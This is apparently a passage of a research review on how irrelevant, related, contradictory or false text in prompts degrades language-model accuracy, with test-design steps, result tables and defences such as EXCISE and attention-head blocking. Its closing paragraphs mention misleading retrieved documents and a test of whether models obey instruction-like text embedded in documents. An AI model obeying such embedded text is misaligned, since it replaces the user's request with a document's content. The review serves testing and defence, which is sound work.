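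1. Choose the type of distractor. Unrelated text is about another topic. Related text shares the topic or wording but doesn't answer the question. Contradictory text gives a different answer to the same question.
2. Write or retrieve the text, and check that the original answer still holds. With contradictory text, decide in advance which source the model should trust.
3. Vary the number of distractors and their position relative to the evidence.
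4. Add a control with neutral text of the same length.
5. Run every question with and without the distractor, several times each, and compare the results question by question.

Luo and colleagues' test handles the first, second and fourth steps well. It has 270 questions about 85 long documents and adds two or four related documents to each. A language model rejected candidate documents whose title and abstract gave away the answer, and a person reviewed the rest. For the control, they used related documents from other questions, which are similar in kind and length but usually about a different topic.

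Skipping the second step can produce a large but meaningless drop in accuracy. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a number from its prompt. The most damaging distractors repeated the evidence sentence with a different number, so the prompt gave several numbers for the same code and a human reader couldn't have told which was right either. Accuracy was 67% with one such distractor, 33% with two, and zero in 15 attempts with fifty. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 2%, close to the model's results. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the distractors had a different label, such as "backup code".

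For the third step, Gu and colleagues placed 200-word distractors between the answer passage and the question. On SQuAD questions, a small model's accuracy fell from 55.1% with the answer passage alone to 47.8% with one distractor and 36.7% with four. The model did best when the answer passage was next to the question, and worst when it was between distractors. Adding distractors also made the prompt longer, so the test needs a control for length.

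*QMFOL* (2026) added 600 tokens of unimportant text to logic problems, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.74% to 75.69%. Adding irrelevant logical rules lowered accuracy more, so the extra length explained little of that drop.

The control should be ordinary, readable text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared several kinds of filler on a 32,000-token retrieval task. Accuracy was 96–99% with neutral filler, but 48–54% when the same filler was hidden from the model but kept its place in the prompt. Blank space is also unsuitable. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

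*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) pads prompts with unrelated passages from the same dataset. It cuts the passages into 128-token pieces, discards any that contain the correct answer, and adds remaining pieces until the prompt reaches a fixed length.

### Results on newer models

Luo and colleagues' comparison of related and unrelated documents gave these accuracies, in percent:

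| Model | Source only | Two unrelated | Two related | Four unrelated | Four related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

gpt-5-mini's score fell 3.0 to 4.1 points more with related documents than with unrelated ones, a difference of 8 to 11 questions. The difference is statistically significant when the results for both document counts are combined. The other two models show no consistent pattern.

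#### Stable averages and unstable answers

An average can hide changes in both directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. They ran each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. If Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question i, and there are N questions, then

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

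instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Suppose the added text lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 40% on one question and raises it from 40% to 80% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 40 points. Random variation between runs also produces instability, so Zhang and colleagues estimated and subtracted that amount. They also measured the average drop on the 10% of questions where the success rate fell most. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

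| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Drop on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, so a tester can't use one model to find the questions that are risky for another. A model was somewhat more likely to change its answer when it was already uncertain, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the answer would get better or worse. Average scores also changed in some cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on short factual questions.

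#### Reasoning models in noisy prompts

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Each question came with no distractor, random documents, a random chat history or text designed to look relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the relevant-looking text, and a language model checked that the text neither changed nor revealed the answer. The table gives scores for two of the models.

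| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean | Random documents | Relevant-looking | gpt-oss-120b: clean | Random documents | Relevant-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents (MuSiQue) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBEH-Mini) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 35.2 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 33.6 |
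| Retail tasks with tools (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 25.2 | 67.8 | 56.9 | 25.4 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 74.4 |

On most of these tasks, though not in maths, scores fell furthest when the distracting text looked relevant. Unrelated text could also lower scores sharply. A random chat history reduced Gemini's score on the retail tasks from 74.8 to 40.0.

The drop of "up to 80%" that Lee and colleagues report in state-of-the-art models comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They average scores using the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. That model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled its average down. With an ordinary average, its drop is 45%, and Gemini's is 29% instead of 38%.

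They also blame random distractors for Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias test, but in their results relevant-looking text caused that fall, and the score with random documents was 90.0.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Suppose a farmer picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than usual. The total is still 70, but a model might subtract the five. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, like the one about size, to school maths problems and found that models' performance dropped by up to 65%.

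Distracting text often affects more recent models less. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in several languages, irrelevant context lowered accuracy only slightly. When the test also changed the numbers in the problem, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points. Changing the numbers caused large drops even without irrelevant context, so the irrelevant context can't explain the whole loss. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added needless steps to a worked solution. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%, while the much smaller Ministral 3B fell from 99% to 93%.

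The effect of a distractor also depends on its content. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distractors fixed and made them more similar to the target. Accuracy fell on maths problems and especially on analogy problems, where each distractor suggested another possible rule. It did not fall on a task where the names in the question identified the relevant facts.

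### When longer reasoning helps

Turning on reasoning can make the same model more robust. In *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B lost 29.7 points on medical questions with distracting sentences when its thinking mode was off and 20.5 when it was on. Zhang and colleagues also found that more reasoning partly reduced instability. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better than standard ones on maths problems with distractors, but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens.

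Reasoning doesn't always help models resist distracting text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to graduate economics problems, and models lost about 12 points whether or not they reasoned by default. Models without reasoning tended to settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered between answers. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, while the non-reasoning Gemma 3 27B stayed at 100% with 128 rules.

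Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned longer and made more mistakes when the distractor was more similar to the question. They conclude that extra reasoning often makes the problem worse. But a model may reason longer because a question is hard, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the mistakes. A fairer test would give the model different reasoning limits on the same questions.

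Irrelevant text can also shorten models' reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports this effect when a problem came with long irrelevant context or followed unrelated tasks. A tester should therefore record the length of the reasoning as well as the answer.

### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

An irrelevant sentence can lower a model's support for the correct answer without suggesting another. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, illustrate this with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They measured how added text changed the logit of "Berlin", the score the model converts into a probability.

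| Added text | Type | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | correct evidence | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | related | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | irrelevant | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | contradictory | −2.6 |

The related sentence helped here because it showed the model what kind of answer to give. Related text isn't always harmful, so a tester has to measure its effect.

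Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention heads, components that gather information from earlier words. Each head divides its attention among those words in shares that add up to 1. When the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence, some heads gave it part of their attention. This raised the scores of words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin", which fell mainly because the same heads contributed less information from the question.

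Blocking an attention head's access to the added text shifts the attention it gave that text to the question. If a head gives 40% of its attention to an irrelevant sentence, blocking it multiplies the weights on the other words by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. On four tasks, blocking access for about ten heads, 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and largely preserved the benefit of useful evidence. Blocking access for twenty heads recovered only 30.5%, because some of them also attend to useful text.

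These results come from open base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method also requires the context part of the prompt to be specified, and it doesn't identify what is relevant.

### Finding and removing distracting sentences

Hong and colleagues tried to remove a distractor without knowing in advance which sentence it was. In one medical question, the distractor was a sentence about the patient's aunt's parrot, which has "teardrop-shaped feathers". Adding it changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. When the model reasoned step by step, it described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

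GPT-OSS-120B wrote candidate distractors, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that moved that model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought any distractor changed the correct answer. Nine other models or settings lost 19 to 32 points.

EXCISE has four steps:

1. Record the model's lead for its chosen answer over the second choice.
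2. Block the model's attention to each sentence in turn, and find the sentence whose removal reduces the lead most.
3. Compare the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case.
4. If the sentence fits the case much less well than the others do, block it and use the new answer. Otherwise, keep the original answer.

In an invented example, the lead is 2.0. Blocking a symptom reduces it to 1.5, while blocking the parrot sentence reduces it to −1.0, which means another answer now scores higher. The parrot sentence has the larger effect, so it goes to the third step. That step is necessary because the most influential sentence in an ordinary case is often a key symptom. Without the third step, accuracy on questions with no distractor fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points.

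The table compares EXCISE with two simpler defences, in percentage accuracy.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B: clean | Qwen3-8B: distractor | Llama-3.1-8B: clean | Llama-3.1-8B: distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 40.7 |
| Tell the model to ignore irrelevant text | 64.0 | 33.2 | 61.9 | 40.5 |
| Have the model rewrite the prompt first | 63.6 | 36.5 | 61.1 | 55.7 |
| EXCISE | 61.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 |

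Telling the models to ignore irrelevant text didn't help. Rewriting helped only when the model left out the distractor. EXCISE worked for both models but slightly lowered accuracy on clean questions. It takes 25 forward passes for a case with eight sentences. It also needs multiple-choice answers and access to the model's internals, so a tester can't use it through an ordinary chat interface.

Hong and colleagues also show that a defence can look better than it is. They masked attention heads that earlier studies had linked to distraction, which raised accuracy on questions with distractors from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, the same masking lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The masking made the models avoid whichever option the sentence suggested, whether or not it was correct. Blocking attention to the sentence itself gave about 65% accuracy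 in both cases. Kukreja and colleagues chose their heads differently, so their method may not have this problem, but the same test would show whether it does.

Training on questions with irrelevant context can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents initially lowered a model's scores by 30–40% in relative terms. After this training, the drop was 10%.

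### False documents are a different problem

A model that repeats a false claim from a document may have found the relevant sentence and read it correctly, rather than been distracted. If a document says that the capital of Germany is Munich, "Munich" is the right answer to a question about what the document says. A test with false documents therefore has to specify whether the model should follow the document, use other sources or report the conflict.

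*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) separately measures how often irrelevant text and misleading text turn a model's correct answers about public companies into wrong ones. For questions about key people in the group where each model was least accurate, misleading text did this to about 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's correct answers and 50% of GPT-5's.

In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document to contradict the evidence lowered a model's accuracy on medical questions from 35.09% to 22.81%. EXCISE isn't designed to handle such changes, because a false medical claim may fit the case well, and detecting it requires checking the facts.

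Documents can also contain text that looks like an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models follow such text instead of treating it as part of the document. A model that follows it has confused the document with the user's request, so a tester should count that failure separately from distraction and false claims.
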